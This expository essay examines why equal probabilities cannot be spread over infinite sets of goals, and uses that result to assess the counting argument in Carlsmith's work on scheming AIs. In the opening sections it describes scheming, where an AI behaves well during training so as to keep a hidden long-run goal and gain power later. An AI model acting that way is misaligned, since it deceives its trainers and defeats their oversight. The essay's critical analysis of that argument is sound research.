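# Why there is no uniform probability distribution over infinite and continuous spaces of goals

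## Counting goals and the probability it needs

A uniform probability distribution gives every member of a set of possibilities the same probability. For example, each of the six faces of a fair die has a probability of one sixth. Some infinite sets have no uniform distribution, and others have several that disagree, depending on how one labels the possibilities. This problem used to concern mainly mathematicians and philosophers of probability. It now also matters to a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI), because some writers on AI risk infer what kind of goal a system probably has from the number of goals it could have.

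Here, a goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. One can write a goal as a sentence ("gather as many gold coins as possible"), a computer program that scores outcomes, or a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A goal space is the set of goals under consideration, together with a way of representing them. The definition includes the representation because the same set of goals can look evenly spread in one notation and bunched up in another.

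### The strict counting argument

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether ordinary training methods would produce AI systems that scheme, meaning that they behave well in training to gain power later for some other goal. One of its illustrations is a hypothetical robot that is rewarded for going to one location but whose long-run goal is to reach a different one. If the robot heads for the second location during training, the training process will alter it until it stops doing so. The robot therefore goes where its trainers want during training and keeps its own goal intact for afterwards.

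Carlsmith defines an episode as the stretch of time whose consequences training responds to. Training does not penalize a model for ignoring what happens after the episode ends. A schemer needs a goal that extends past the episode, because otherwise it would have no use for power gained later. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the numbers inside a model, its parameters, in many small steps towards higher reward.

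The strict counting argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. If the trainers reward it for gathering gold coins during the episode, it has to value gold coins during the episode, or something that goes along with them very closely, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with any of a very wide range of goals that reach beyond the episode. It might value paperclips over all time, or staples, or happiness. Each of these gives it a reason to do well in training, provided that scheming really is a good way to get power.
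3. In this sense "more" of the models that do well in training are schemers.
4. So, other things equal, one should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

The argument's last step goes from premises only about what is possible to a conclusion about what is probable. Carlsmith also has doubts about this step, and gives more weight to a looser "hazy" version, in which the variety of scheming goals is only a reason to give the possibility of scheming some substantial weight.

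Carlsmith considers two ways to justify this step. The first is to assume that all the individual models that do well in training earn the same reward and fit SGD's other biases equally well, so SGD is equally likely to arrive at any of them. This is a claim about how training works, and it could be false. The second is to accept that SGD may well favour some models but, since nobody knows which, to treat them all as equally likely to be favoured. Either way, one puts a uniform distribution over individual models and takes the fraction that are schemers as the probability of getting a schemer. In a footnote, Carlsmith grants that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems to be infinite in a way that requires a measure (a rule for assigning sizes to sets) rather than a count.

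### The principle of indifference

Treating the models as equally likely because nobody knows better applies the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when one knows of nothing that favours any of them. John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* traces the idea back through Jacob Bernoulli to a paper Leibniz wrote in 1678. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to define probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided we are equally undecided about each case. AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a reply to Carlsmith, also attributes the step from "more" to "more probable" to this principle, and rejects the step for that reason.

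The principle is easy to apply to a finite list. Suppose an agent has exactly one of ten goals, three of which concern the current episode and seven the long run, and we know nothing else. The principle assigns each goal a probability of 1/10, so the probability of a long-run goal is 7/10. If m of n goals concern the long run, the probability is m/n. This exceeds one half exactly when the long-run goals outnumber the others, so anyone who accepts the principle can infer that a long-run goal is more probable from the fact that the list contains more of them.

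Even so, the answer depends on what we count as a single possibility. If we know nothing about a book's cover, we have no reason to think it red rather than not red, so red gets probability 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to green and 1/2 to blue, and the three add up to more than one. Similarly, if we start from just two possibilities, a goal for the episode and a goal for the long run, the second gets 1/2, whereas the list of ten gave it 7/10. In Carlsmith's example, Bob has gone out to eat in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we don't know which food he prefers. It is tempting to spread the probability over the cuisines rather than the restaurants, and one might likewise spread it over kinds of model rather than individual models.

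According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keynes's remedy was to restrict the principle to a finite number of alternatives, none of which splits into two exclusive alternatives that each have some chance of being true. This rules out "not red", which splits into "blue" and "neither red nor blue". The list of ten goals looks better by this test than the list of two, but even "make staples over all time" splits into making steel staples and making brass ones, and the steel ones can be split again by size. If the splitting never ends, no finite list passes Keynes's test, and the restricted principle never applies.

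### The axioms of probability

The weights given to goals must obey certain rules to count as probabilities. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the standard rules in 1933. Let Ω be the set of all possibilities, in this case the goal space. An event E is a subset of Ω, such as the set of long-run goals, and P(E) is the probability that the agent's actual goal lies in E. The basic theory has three axioms.

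1. No probability is negative: P(E) ≥ 0.
2. The whole space has probability one, because the actual goal lies somewhere in it: P(Ω) = 1.
3. If E and F have no member in common, the probability of getting one or the other is the sum of their probabilities: P(E ∪ F) = P(E) + P(F).

The third axiom is finite additivity. By using it over and over one can add up the probabilities of ten exclusive events, or of a million, and the sum of seven tenths above relied on nothing else. It does not extend to infinitely many events. For those Kolmogorov adopted a stronger axiom, countable additivity, which covers any infinite sequence E1, E2, E3, … of events of which no two share a member:

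P(E1 ∪ E2 ∪ E3 ∪ …) = P(E1) + P(E2) + P(E3) + …

The infinite sum on the right is the number that the running totals approach. Suppose infinitely many goals stand in a list, and the first gets probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. The running totals are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …, and they approach 1, as the second axiom requires. The goals in even positions together get 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. So an infinite set of goals can carry a probability distribution, though the probabilities in this one are far from equal.

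Countable additivity is less firmly established than the other axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), Kolmogorov considered the restriction to countably additive models arbitrary, and whether probabilities must satisfy it is still controversial.

A probability distribution also depends on which sets count as events, since only events have probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a die with infinitely many faces to show how a set can lack a probability. In its example, the events are all the finite sets of faces and all the sets that leave out only finitely many faces. The union of any two events is also an event, and so is the set of all faces outside any event. But the set of even-numbered faces is not an event, because it is infinite and leaves out infinitely many faces, so "the die lands on an even number"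 has no probability. It would have one if the union of any infinite sequence of events also counted as an event, as standard probability theory requires whenever it uses countable additivity. The set of long-run goals may well be like the set of even faces, with infinitely many goals in it and infinitely many outside it.

### Two sizes of infinity and four goal spaces

A set is countably infinite if it is infinite and one can list its members as first, second, third and so on, so that every member has a finite position in the list. The whole numbers are one example. The even numbers are another, although there seem to be only half as many of them, since one can list 2 first, 4 second, 6 third and so on.

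The set of all finite texts is also countable. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are 27 texts of one character, 729 of two and 19,683 of three. We can list the texts by length, and alphabetically within each length. Each length has only finitely many texts, so every text has a place in the list. Programs are finite texts, so the set of all programs is countable too. If we remove the gibberish from the list, the remaining texts are still countable.

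Some sets are too large to fit in any list, even an infinite one. In 1891 Georg Cantor published a proof of this, the diagonal argument, which also applies to goals. Suppose there are infinitely many outcomes, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a goal consists of a yes or a no for each. Given any list of these goals, we can build a new goal that differs from the first goal on outcome 1, from the second on outcome 2, and so on. The new goal differs from every goal on the list, so no list contains them all, which means the set of these goals is uncountable. The numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable for the same reason, with decimal digits in place of yes and no.

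Four goal spaces cover the cases in which people have tried to give goals equal weight.

The simplest case is a finite list, like the ten goals above. Carlsmith points out that a neural network on a computer has only finitely many possible parameter settings, so they could literally be counted. But if every setting had equal weight, a goal that many settings produce would get more probability than a goal that few produce.

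The second space contains all goals that have a finite description, whether in English or as a program. It is countably infinite. Two descriptions may describe the same goal, so choosing the space includes deciding whether to count that goal once or twice.

In the third, the number of possible outcomes is fixed at n, and a goal assigns each outcome a utility from 0 to 1. With three outcomes, a goal might be (1, 0.4, 0), which means the agent likes the first outcome best, the third least, and the second somewhat less than halfway up the scale. Each of these goals is a point in a cube with sides of length one. With n outcomes, each goal is a point in [0,1]ⁿ, the n-dimensional version of the cube. This space is uncountable, but n numbers are enough to specify any goal in it.

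The fourth space consists of utility functions over infinitely many outcomes. It is also uncountable, because the yes-or-no goals alone are uncountable. A goal in this space may take infinitely many numbers to specify.

### Goals for the episode and goals for the long run

A small family of goals in the second space is enough to raise the problem. Suppose trainers reward a model for gathering gold coins, and none of the coins in training has a serial number. Let W1 be the goal of gathering gold coins within the current episode, with a coin with serial number 1 counting double. W2 is the same except that the coin numbered 2 counts double, and so on without end. B1, B2, B3 and so on are the corresponding goals for gold coins over all time.

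These are all different goals, but training rewards the W goals equally because the numbered coins never appear. Carlsmith gives a similar case, in which a model trained with coins as the only round gold objects acquires the goal of getting round gold things in general and earns full reward. A fairly specific goal can therefore have infinitely many variants that do equally well in training. The B goals also earn full reward if scheming is worthwhile. A model with a B goal is a schemer only if it also works out that good behaviour now will bring it power later, and if that power is worth the effort.

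Carlsmith observes that people who expect long-run goals because goals come without time limits by default are in effect making a counting argument, that goals reaching past the episode far outnumber those that stop at its end. Matching the goals in this family one to one doesn't support this claim, because W1 goes with B1, W2 with B2 and so on, with none left over. But one can also match each W goal with ten B goals, B1 to B10 for W1, B11 to B20 for W2 and so on, or each B goal with ten W goals, and again none are left over. Laplace's fraction can't give the share of goals that are of type B either, because the number of favourable cases and the number of all cases are both infinite.

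## Why equal probabilities fail on a countably infinite set of goals

The standard axioms of probability don't allow equal probabilities on a countably infinite set, whatever its members are. So we can't avoid Laplace's fraction by giving every W and B goal the same probability and adding up the probabilities of the B goals.

### The proof

Put the goals in a single list, W1, B1, W2, B2 and so on, and suppose that each has the same probability e.

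1. The agent has exactly one of these goals, so the goals are exclusive possibilities that together make up the whole space Ω.
2. The whole space has probability one: P(Ω) = 1.
3. By countable additivity, P(Ω) is the sum of the probabilities of the single goals, so 1 = e + e + e + …
4. Suppose e is above 0. The first N goals then have a total probability of Ne, which passes 1 as soon as N exceeds 1/e. If e is one in a million, the first 1,000,001 goals already have too much. The running totals grow without limit, so the sum is infinite.
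5. Suppose e is 0. Every running total is then 0, so the sum is 0.
6. Probabilities can't be negative, so there are no other cases. The sum is never 1, which contradicts line 3.

Line 4 needs only finite additivity, because the total exceeds 1 after finitely many goals. Countable additivity is needed only to rule out e = 0.

Philosophers usually discuss this result as a lottery with one ticket for every positive whole number. They name it after Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who thought such a lottery should make sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* describes a version by Storrs McCall and D. M. Armstrong in which God draws the number and the winner receives eternal salvation.

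Wenmackers (2023), in *Uniform probability in cosmology*, traces the contradiction to requirements that can't all hold together. Each of the substitutes for a uniform distribution gives up at least one of them:

- Probabilities are real numbers. Without this premise, every goal can have the same infinitesimal probability, which is above zero but smaller than 1/N for every whole number N. The total in line 4 then never passes 1, though one also needs a new rule for infinite sums.
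- The total is one. An improper distribution drops this premise, for example by giving each goal a weight of 1 and the whole set an infinite weight. Every infinite set of goals then has infinite weight, so the weights can't distinguish the B goals from the W goals, or from all the goals together.
- Probabilities are countably additive. De Finetti dropped this premise and gave every ticket probability zero. Natural density and other limiting ratios also do without it.
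- All the goals have the same probability. Distributions that give shorter programs more weight drop this premise and keep the standard axioms.

### How unequal the probabilities must be

Under the standard axioms, the goals must have extremely unequal probabilities. If k goals each have probability at least e, where e is positive, their total probability is at least ke. This total can't exceed 1, so k is at most 1/e. For example, at most 100 goals can have a probability of 1% or more, and at most a million can have a probability of one in a million or more.

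If we add up the probabilities in the order of the list, the running totals approach 1 by countable additivity, so at some point they pass 0.99. The goals up to that point form a finite set with at least 99% of the probability, and the infinitely many goals after it together have at most 1%. The same argument works for 99.9999%, or any other percentage below 100%.

Even roughly equal probabilities are impossible. At least one goal must have a positive probability, because otherwise the total would be zero, as the blog post *Uniform Probability on Infinite Spaces Considered Harmful* (2009) points out for whole numbers. Call that probability p, and suppose that every other goal has a probability of at least p/1,000,000. Then infinitely many goals have at least that probability, but at most 1,000,000/p goals can, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

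In the running example, if we assign the earlier weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to the goals in the order W1, B1, W2, B2 and so on, the first seven goals (W1 to W4 and B1 to B3) have 127/128, or 99.2%, of the probability. The B goals, in the even positions, have a total of 1/3. If we swap the goals in each pair, so that the list begins B1, W1, B2, W2, their total rises to 2/3.

We can give the B goals any total probability p between 0 and 1 by giving each Bn the probability p/2ⁿ and each Wn the probability (1 − p)/2ⁿ. This distribution satisfies all the axioms. With p = 1/2, each B goal is as probable as its W partner, but B1 is still twice as probable as B2. We therefore can't infer anything about the probability of a long-run goal from the fact that there are infinitely many goals of each type.

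De Finetti thought this concentration was a reason to reject countable additivity. *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* (Bartha, 2004) quotes his complaint that the axiom makes us assign "practically the entire probability to some finite set of events", perhaps an arbitrary one. Kevin Kelly, a philosopher of science, has a similar complaint about scientific laws. If a law has a counterexample somewhere in the future, countable additivity makes us expect it within some finite time rather than in the infinite time after that. Applied to goals, the complaint is that countable additivity makes a person favour some goals even when they have no reason to.

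### Infinite sets that do have a uniform distribution

Some infinite sets do have a uniform distribution. Suppose a goal consists of a single utility between 0 and 1, and the probability of each range of utilities equals its length. A utility between 0.2 and 0.5 then has probability 0.3. This distribution is countably additive, its total is 1, and it gives ranges of the same length the same probability. Each exact utility has probability zero, as in line 5 of the proof, but this causes no contradiction because countable additivity applies only to countably many probabilities, and there are uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1.

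A uniform distribution must do more than give every single point the same probability, since many lopsided distributions also give every point probability zero. *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* (2014) offers a test. If we learn that the utility lies in some suitable smaller set, our new probabilities should be uniform over that set. For example, if we learn that the utility is below 0.5, the probability that it is between 0 and 0.1 should be one fifth.

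A uniform distribution over an agent's possible utility functions also requires the range of utilities to be finite. Wenmackers notes that a uniform distribution over all the real numbers is just as paradoxical as one over the whole numbers. The number line can be divided into countably many intervals of length one, and a uniform distribution would have to give them all the same probability, so the proof above applies with intervals in place of goals. This problem doesn't arise for the cube of utility functions, because its utilities run only from 0 to 1.

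### Can a machine draw a whole number fairly?

The result is about mathematical functions that obey certain axioms, so a physical process might still be able to pick a whole number without favouring any. In *How to build an infinite lottery machine* (2017), the philosopher of science John Norton points out that the theorem alone can't rule out such a machine, because the machine's chances might not be real-valued and countably additive. The paper considers several designs, some of them physically extravagant.

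Ordinary randomisers tend to favour small numbers. Norton takes an example from a 1977 article by S. Spielman, in which we write out a binary number by tossing one coin to choose each digit and another to decide whether to stop. The number has at most n digits with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. It is therefore almost certain to be below 2¹⁰⁰, although infinitely many numbers are larger than that.

Another design starts from a method that picks fairly among finitely many numbers. A flea on a track of 100 cells jumps from cell 1 to cell 2 with probability 99/100, from cell 2 to cell 3 with probability 98/99, and so on, down to 1/2 for the last jump. It stops in cell 1 with probability 1/100. It stops in cell 2 with probability 99/100 × 1/99, which is also 1/100, and the same cancellation works for every other cell. But as the track gets longer, the probability of each jump approaches 1. On an infinite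 track, each jump would have probability 1, so the flea would never stop.

Norton also lets the flea wander in both directions. At each step it stays put with probability 1/2 and moves one cell left or right with probability 1/4 each, so its probable position spreads out more and more evenly. Even if the flea could take infinitely many steps in a finite time, it would not end up in each cell with equal probability. The probability that it ever settles down is zero, so it has no definite position at the end.

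A pointer spun on a dial can stop at uncountably many angles. Norton therefore counts only the rational angles, those that are a fraction such as 1/2 or 3511/4157 of a full turn, because we can number them. Each rational angle has probability zero, so by countable additivity the set of all of them has probability zero too. Even if we spin the pointer infinitely many times, the probability that it ever stops at a rational angle is still zero.

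Norton's favourite design was an infinite grid of coins. A row stands for the number n if it shows n heads and then tails for ever, and the first row that stands for a number gives the result. The grid gives a result with probability zero, as Norton and Pruss (2017) explain in their *Correction* to the paper. An endless run of tails has probability zero, so a given row has probability zero of standing for any particular number, and summing over the numbers and then over the rows still gives zero. Norton had originally argued that getting a result had no defined probability and was therefore at least possible. In a course chapter from 2021, also titled *How to Build An Infinite Lottery Machine*, he calls this error his greatest blunder in print.

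Norton's *How NOT to build an infinite lottery machine* (2020) argues that every design based on coins, dice or pointers must fail. The machine needs a set of outcomes for each whole number, and these sets must be equally probable. If each set has a positive probability, the probabilities of finitely many sets add up to more than 1. If each has probability zero, so does the event that the machine returns any number at all. The only alternative is to use sets with no defined probability, which mathematicians call nonmeasurable.

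We can get such sets from the spinning pointer. We put two angles in the same group if they differ by a rational fraction of a turn, then pick one angle from each group and call the resulting set V. Rotating V by each rational fraction of a turn gives countably many copies. They don't overlap, and together they cover the dial, so the pointer always stops in exactly one. The spin doesn't favour any copy, because each is a rotation of the others. Pruss (2014) uses the same idea to get a fair lottery from an infinite sequence of coin tosses.

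Nobody can read the result. We know that V exists only from the axiom of choice, an axiom of standard set theory which guarantees that one can pick a member from each group but gives no rule for picking. Without a rule, we can't work out which copy of V contains the angle where the pointer stopped. Finite additivity lets us give each copy probability zero but doesn't help us identify the copies. Norton has no complete proof that nonmeasurable sets always lack an explicit definition. The argument relies on a theorem that Robert Solovay published in 1970, which comes close to proving it, and on the fact that nobody has found a counterexample in nearly a century.

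Norton allows one exception, from quantum mechanics. A particle with an exact momentum is equally likely to be found in any two regions of the same size. If we divide an infinite line into numbered intervals of equal length and measure the particle's position, the number of the interval where we find it is fairly chosen. The usual rule for quantum probabilities doesn't fully apply to such a particle, because its wave has an infinite total that we can't scale to one, and Norton accepts that these chances aren't probabilities. Norton also cites the philosopher John Earman's concern that quantum theory probably excludes such states.

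Hoek (2021), in *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis*, argues that a fair draw is impossible because physical chances must be countably additive. Suppose a shaman claims to draw the number 1 with chance 1/4, 2 with chance 1/8, 3 with chance 1/16 and so on. These chances add up to only 1/2, although some number always comes up. A rival hypothesis is that the number comes from tossing a coin until it lands heads and counting the tosses, which gives the chances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every number is twice as likely on the rival hypothesis, so any result is evidence against the shaman. Hoek shows that any chances that violate countable additivity have a rival that fits every possible result better. In a fair draw each number has chance zero, so the coin-tossing hypothesis fits every result better by an even wider margin.

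### Processes that produce a goal

Suppose that training gives an AI system a goal from an infinite list, and that the probabilities are countably additive. Training then can't be equally likely to produce each goal on the list. Some finite set of goals must have at least 99% of the probability, and that set might consist mostly of W goals or mostly of B goals. Finding out which requires evidence about training, because the number of possible goals is the same either way. This limits the first of Carlsmith's two justifications, that SGD is equally likely to arrive at any of the models that do well. That could be true of a finite set of models, but a similar claim can't be true of an infinite list of goals.

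Carlsmith's other justification is that we don't know what SGD favours, which makes equal probabilities harder to dismiss. Bartha compares the lottery to choosing at random between two identical-looking coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. We know the coin we chose is biased, but we should still give heads a probability of 1/2. Similarly, for every process that favours one goal over another, there is a possible process with the two goals swapped. If we don't know which process is at work, we might consider the two goals equally probable.

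Bartha grants that this only moves the disagreement to how to weight the processes. If each possible process has countably additive chances, and our beliefs about which process is at work are also countably additive, then so are our beliefs about the goal. We must then put 99% of our probability on some finite set of goals, and the chances are concentrated in the same way. So anyone who wants to give every goal the same probability out of ignorance has to break one of the standard rules for beliefs, even if all the physical chances satisfy them.

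## Keeping equal chances by changing the rules of probability

Every goal on an infinite list can have the same probability if we change an axiom of probability. The two main ways are to give each goal probability zero, following de Finetti, or to give each an infinitesimal probability. Mathematicians have proved that both kinds of probability exist, but philosophers still disagree about whether a reasonable person could hold beliefs of either kind.

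### Probability zero for every goal

If probabilities need only be finitely additive, the proof in the last section no longer rules out e = 0. Any finite set of goals then has probability 0, because finitely many zeros add up to 0, and the set of all the other goals has probability 1. The B goals and the W goals together make up the whole space, so their probabilities add up to 1, but the zeros don't determine how much of that total belongs to the B goals.

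We can start building such a measure by listing the goals in the order W1, B1, W2, B2 and so on, and tracking what share of the first n goals belongs to a given set as n grows. For the B goals, the shares are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on. They approach 1/2, which is the natural density of the B goals in this list.

Some sets have shares that never settle on one value. One example, the striped set, contains the goals in position 1, positions 4 to 7, positions 16 to 31 and so on, with each block twice as long as the gap before it. It contains 5 of the first 7 goals, 5 of the first 15, 21 of the first 31 and 21 of the first 63. Its share keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3.

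The Hahn-Banach theorem provides one way to give such a set a probability. The limit of the sum of two convergent sequences is the sum of their limits, and a sequence that stays between 1/3 and 2/3 can't have a limit outside that range. The theorem guarantees that we can extend limits to every bounded sequence, including those that never settle down, and keep both properties. *Fair infinite lotteries* (Wenmackers and Horsten, 2010) describes the resulting measure, in which a set's probability is the extended limit of its shares of the first n goals. If two sets have no member in common, their shares add up at every n, so their probabilities add up too. A single goal's share is at most 1/n, so its probability is 0.

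The other way uses a free ultrafilter, which is a collection of sets of positions that we treat as "large". The collection must obey three rules. Any set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large. The overlap of two large sets is large. For every set of positions, exactly one of the set and its complement is large.

With an ultrafilter we can find a value for any sequence of shares by repeated halving. Either the positions where the share is at most 1/2 form a large set, or the remaining positions do. We keep the half of the range that goes with the large set and repeat the process, which narrows the range toward a single number. For some ultrafilters, the positions 7, 31, 127 and so on form a large set, and the striped set has probability 2/3. For others, the positions 3, 15, 63 and so on form a large set, and its probability is 1/3.

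So there are many such measures, and nobody can write one down in full. *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* points out that proving even one exists requires some form of the axiom of choice, which Norton's lottery with the spinning pointer also needed.

### How much equality to ask for

A probability of 0 for every goal is a very weak kind of equality. *The supertask of an infinite lottery* (Kerkvliet, 2015) shows this by analysing a lottery that Hansen proposed, in which infinitely many gods draw a number from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for every positive whole number. God k acts at time 1/k, so gods with higher numbers act earlier, and no god is first. In Kerkvliet's version, god k finds k + 1 balls and removes one at random. After god 1 acts, one ball is left.

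If ball 7 is still there when god k arrives, it survives to the end with probability k/(k+1) × … × 2/3 × 1/2, which equals 1/(k+1). This holds for every k, so the probability that ball 7 is the final ball must be 0. The same is true of every other ball, and no god favours one ball over another. Yet Kerkvliet proves that these rules allow the final ball to be even with any probability from 0 to 1. To get 1/3, for example, we can build a finite set of balls one at a time, adding an odd ball whenever more than a third of the set is even, and an even one otherwise. Every ball eventually enters the set, and the share of even balls approaches 1/3.

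The proof uses only one fact about the even numbers, which is that there are infinitely many of them and infinitely many other numbers. There are also infinitely many B goals and infinitely many other goals. So if we require only that every single goal has probability 0, the B goals can have any probability from 0 to 1.

Schirokauer and Kadane studied three stronger requirements. From weakest to strongest, they are:

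1. For every whole number m, the positions that leave the same remainder when divided by m have a total probability of 1/m. For example, every third position, starting anywhere, gets 1/3.
2. If we move every member of a set one place along the list, its probability stays the same. This implies the requirement about remainders, because the m sets of positions are shifted copies of one another and their probabilities add up to 1.
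3. Every set that has a natural density has that density as its probability.

In the order W1, B1, W2, B2 and so on, the B goals occupy the even positions, so the requirement about remainders is enough to give them probability 1/2. But the striped set has no natural density, and measures that satisfy all three requirements assign it different probabilities.

Kerkvliet and Ronald Meester look for a requirement that settles more cases, and they propose one about thinning out a set. If we take the even positions and keep every third one, we get 6, 12, 18 and so on, and it seems the probability should be 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. They require this multiplication to work whenever the starting set has a natural density, whatever pattern we use to thin it. They also add two technical conditions. One is that a set can't be less probable than another if it has at least as many members up to every point in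 the list.

These conditions fix the probability of many sets that have no natural density. That probability is the set's logarithmic density, which is its share of the total weight when the nth position has weight 1/n. Positions 4 to 7 have a total weight of 0.76, positions 8 to 15 have 0.73 and positions 16 to 31 have 0.71. The weights of later blocks and gaps approach the same value, so the striped set has probability 1/2. Kerkvliet and Meester also prove that their conditions don't fix a probability for every set. They take the order of the list as given, although a different order can change the probabilities.

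### A free bet on every ticket

The best-known argument for countable additivity tries to show that anyone who breaks it will accept a sure loss. Suppose an agent thinks each ticket in a fair infinite lottery has probability 0 of winning. A bet that pays $1 if ticket 1 wins is then worth nothing to the agent, who might as well give it away. The same is true of a bet on any other ticket. But if the agent gives away a bet on every ticket, exactly one bet wins and the agent loses $1.

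The argument works for any probabilities that add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.6, the agent sells all the bets for a total of 60 cents and then pays out a dollar. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they use similar arguments to defend the other axioms of probability.

De Finetti knew about the free bets and didn't think they mattered. Dutch book arguments assume that if each bet is fair, all of them taken together are fair too. According to Howson's *Beyond finite additivity* (2024), de Finetti thought this was roughly true of a few small bets, and the arguments for the other axioms never need more than three bets at once. Assuming it for infinitely many bets means assuming much of what the argument is meant to prove. De Finetti therefore counted beliefs as coherent if no finite set of bets guarantees a loss, and the fair lottery passes that test.

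Even an agent that thinks a loss has probability 0 has no reason to give a bet away, because it can only lose money by doing so. Easwaran's *Why Countable Additivity?* avoids this problem by making each bet strictly favourable to the agent, an idea from Brian Skyrms. Suppose a customer pays 1/3 of a dollar for the bet on ticket 1, 1/9 for the bet on ticket 2, 1/27 for the bet on ticket 3 and so on. The agent thinks each bet is worthless and is glad to sell it for any positive amount. The payments add up to 50 cents, but the agent then has to pay out a dollar.

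The small payments also keep the argument from ruling out the uniform distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1. Jon Williamson defended countable additivity in 1999 with bets at exactly fair prices. Easwaran points out that this version does rule out that distribution, since an agent who gives each exact number probability 0 could give away a bet on every one of them. If the customer must pay something for each bet, the argument no longer applies to these bets, because uncountably many positive payments always have an infinite total. The improved argument therefore supports additivity only for countable collections of events.

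Vann McGee raised a different difficulty, also in 1999. With infinitely many bets, even someone who obeys countable additivity can face a sure loss. McGee's bets are about when a fair coin first lands tails:

- Bet 1 loses £1 if the first toss is heads and wins £3 if it is tails.
- Bet 2 loses £4 if the first tail comes on toss 1, and wins £12 if it comes on toss 2.
- Bet 3 loses £12 if the first tail comes on toss 2, and wins £32 if it comes on toss 3.
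- The later bets follow the same pattern.

Each bet is worth £1 on average. For example, bet 2 is worth −4 × 1/2 + 12 × 1/4 = 1. But if the first tail comes on toss 1, the bettor wins £3 and loses £4. If it comes on toss 2, the bettor loses £1, wins £12 and loses £12. The bettor loses £1 overall in every case, even if the coin lands heads for ever. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew concludes that a sure loss from infinitely many bets is not a sign of irrational beliefs.

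Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, replies that McGee's bets cause trouble because the stakes grow without limit. After n bets the bettor expects to be £n ahead, although the whole series loses £1. The statistician David Freedman proved that if the running totals must stay below some fixed limit, the people who can be made to lose for certain are exactly those who violate countable additivity. The free lottery bets meet this condition because no more than a dollar ever changes hands.

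Lopez-Wild prefers a broader condition, that the expected value of the first n bets must approach the expected value of the whole series as n grows. The free bets don't meet this condition, because by the agent's own probabilities it expects to lose nothing on the first n bets, however large n is, but $1 on all of them together. The argument therefore needs both Freedman's limit on the stakes and the assumption de Finetti rejected, that an agent who accepts each of infinitely many bets must accept them all at once.

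Bartha accepts the Dutch book argument but thinks an agent can avoid a Dutch book while treating all the tickets alike, by having no price for a bet on any single ticket. Any positive price is too high, because enough tickets at that price would cost more than the prize, and a price of zero is too low, because the ticket might win. The agent can still compare tickets. A deal in which the agent receives $1 if ticket 5 wins and pays $1 if ticket 8 wins is fair, which is all Bartha means by calling the two tickets equally probable. Countable additivity doesn't apply here, because no single ticket has a probability. But where single tickets do have probabilities, Bartha thinks they must be countably additive, so he thinks de Finetti was wrong to give every ticket a probability of zero.

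### Two lotteries that give opposite certainties

Another objection to mere finite additivity doesn't involve money. Suppose we draw a number i from one fair infinite lottery and, independently, a number j from another. How probable is it that j is greater than i?

If we look at i first and it is 17, then j is greater than i unless j is between 1 and 17. Those numbers have a total probability of 0, so we should be certain that j is greater. The same is true for any other value of i. But if we look at j first and it is 40, then j is greater than i only if i is between 1 and 39. Those numbers also have a total probability of 0, so we should be certain that j is not greater, whatever j is. Before looking at either number, we know that we'll be certain of one answer if we look at i first and of the opposite answer if we look at j first.

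Philosophers call these probabilities non-conglomerable. Suppose we divide the possibilities into cases, and an event's probability in every case lies within some range. Conglomerability requires its overall probability to lie within that range too. If we divide by the value of i, the probability that j is greater than i must be 1, but if we divide by the value of j, it must be 0. Any answer violates at least one of these requirements, and the symmetrical answer of 1/2 violates both.

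A defender of de Finetti could object that "i is 17" itself has probability 0, and that the usual formula for conditional probability divides by the probability of what we have learned. Lester Dubins found an example that avoids this problem, which Howson discusses. A number appears on a screen. It comes either from a fair infinite lottery or from tossing a coin until it lands heads and counting the tosses, and we give each of these two sources a probability of 1/2. Suppose the number is n. The lottery had probability 0 of producing it, and the coin had probability 1/2ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem,

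P(coin | n) = (1/2 × 1/2ⁿ) / (1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2ⁿ) = 1.

So whatever number appears, we become certain that it came from the coin. We know this before we look, yet we start out thinking the lottery is just as probable.

De Finetti replied that such results are "paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them", and suggested a better way to bet. We choose a cutoff, such as 10, and bet on the coin if the number is at or below it and on the lottery if it is above. If the number came from the lottery, we win with probability 1. If it came from the coin, we lose only if it took more than 10 tosses, which has probability 1/1024. Overall we lose with probability 1/2048, while someone who follows Bayes' theorem always bets on the coin and loses half the time. A higher cutoff makes losing less likely. Howson agrees that this is a sound way to bet, but thinks it doesn't reconcile the initial probability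 of 1/2 with the certainty we know we will have once we see the number.

Howson had once sided with de Finetti. *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (Howson 2014) defended the rejection of countable additivity and argued that Dubins's example is not really a paradox. Its solution was to give up conditionalisation, the rule that when we learn something, our new probabilities should equal our old ones conditional on it. In the 2024 article, Howson calls this "a strategy of despair", because Bayesians think conditionalisation is how we learn from experience.

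The 2024 article gives up the fair lottery instead. Howson starts from the idea that if we are certain of some premises, we should be certain of whatever follows from them. Finite additivity guarantees this for any finite number of premises. Howson proposes to extend this guarantee to countably many, so that if each premise has probability 1, the probability that they are all true is also 1. In a fair infinite lottery, "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on each have probability 1. Howson's rule then makes it certain that every ticket loses, which contradicts the requirement that one ticket wins. The rule is weaker than countable additivity, and Howson leaves open whether to accept countable additivity itself.

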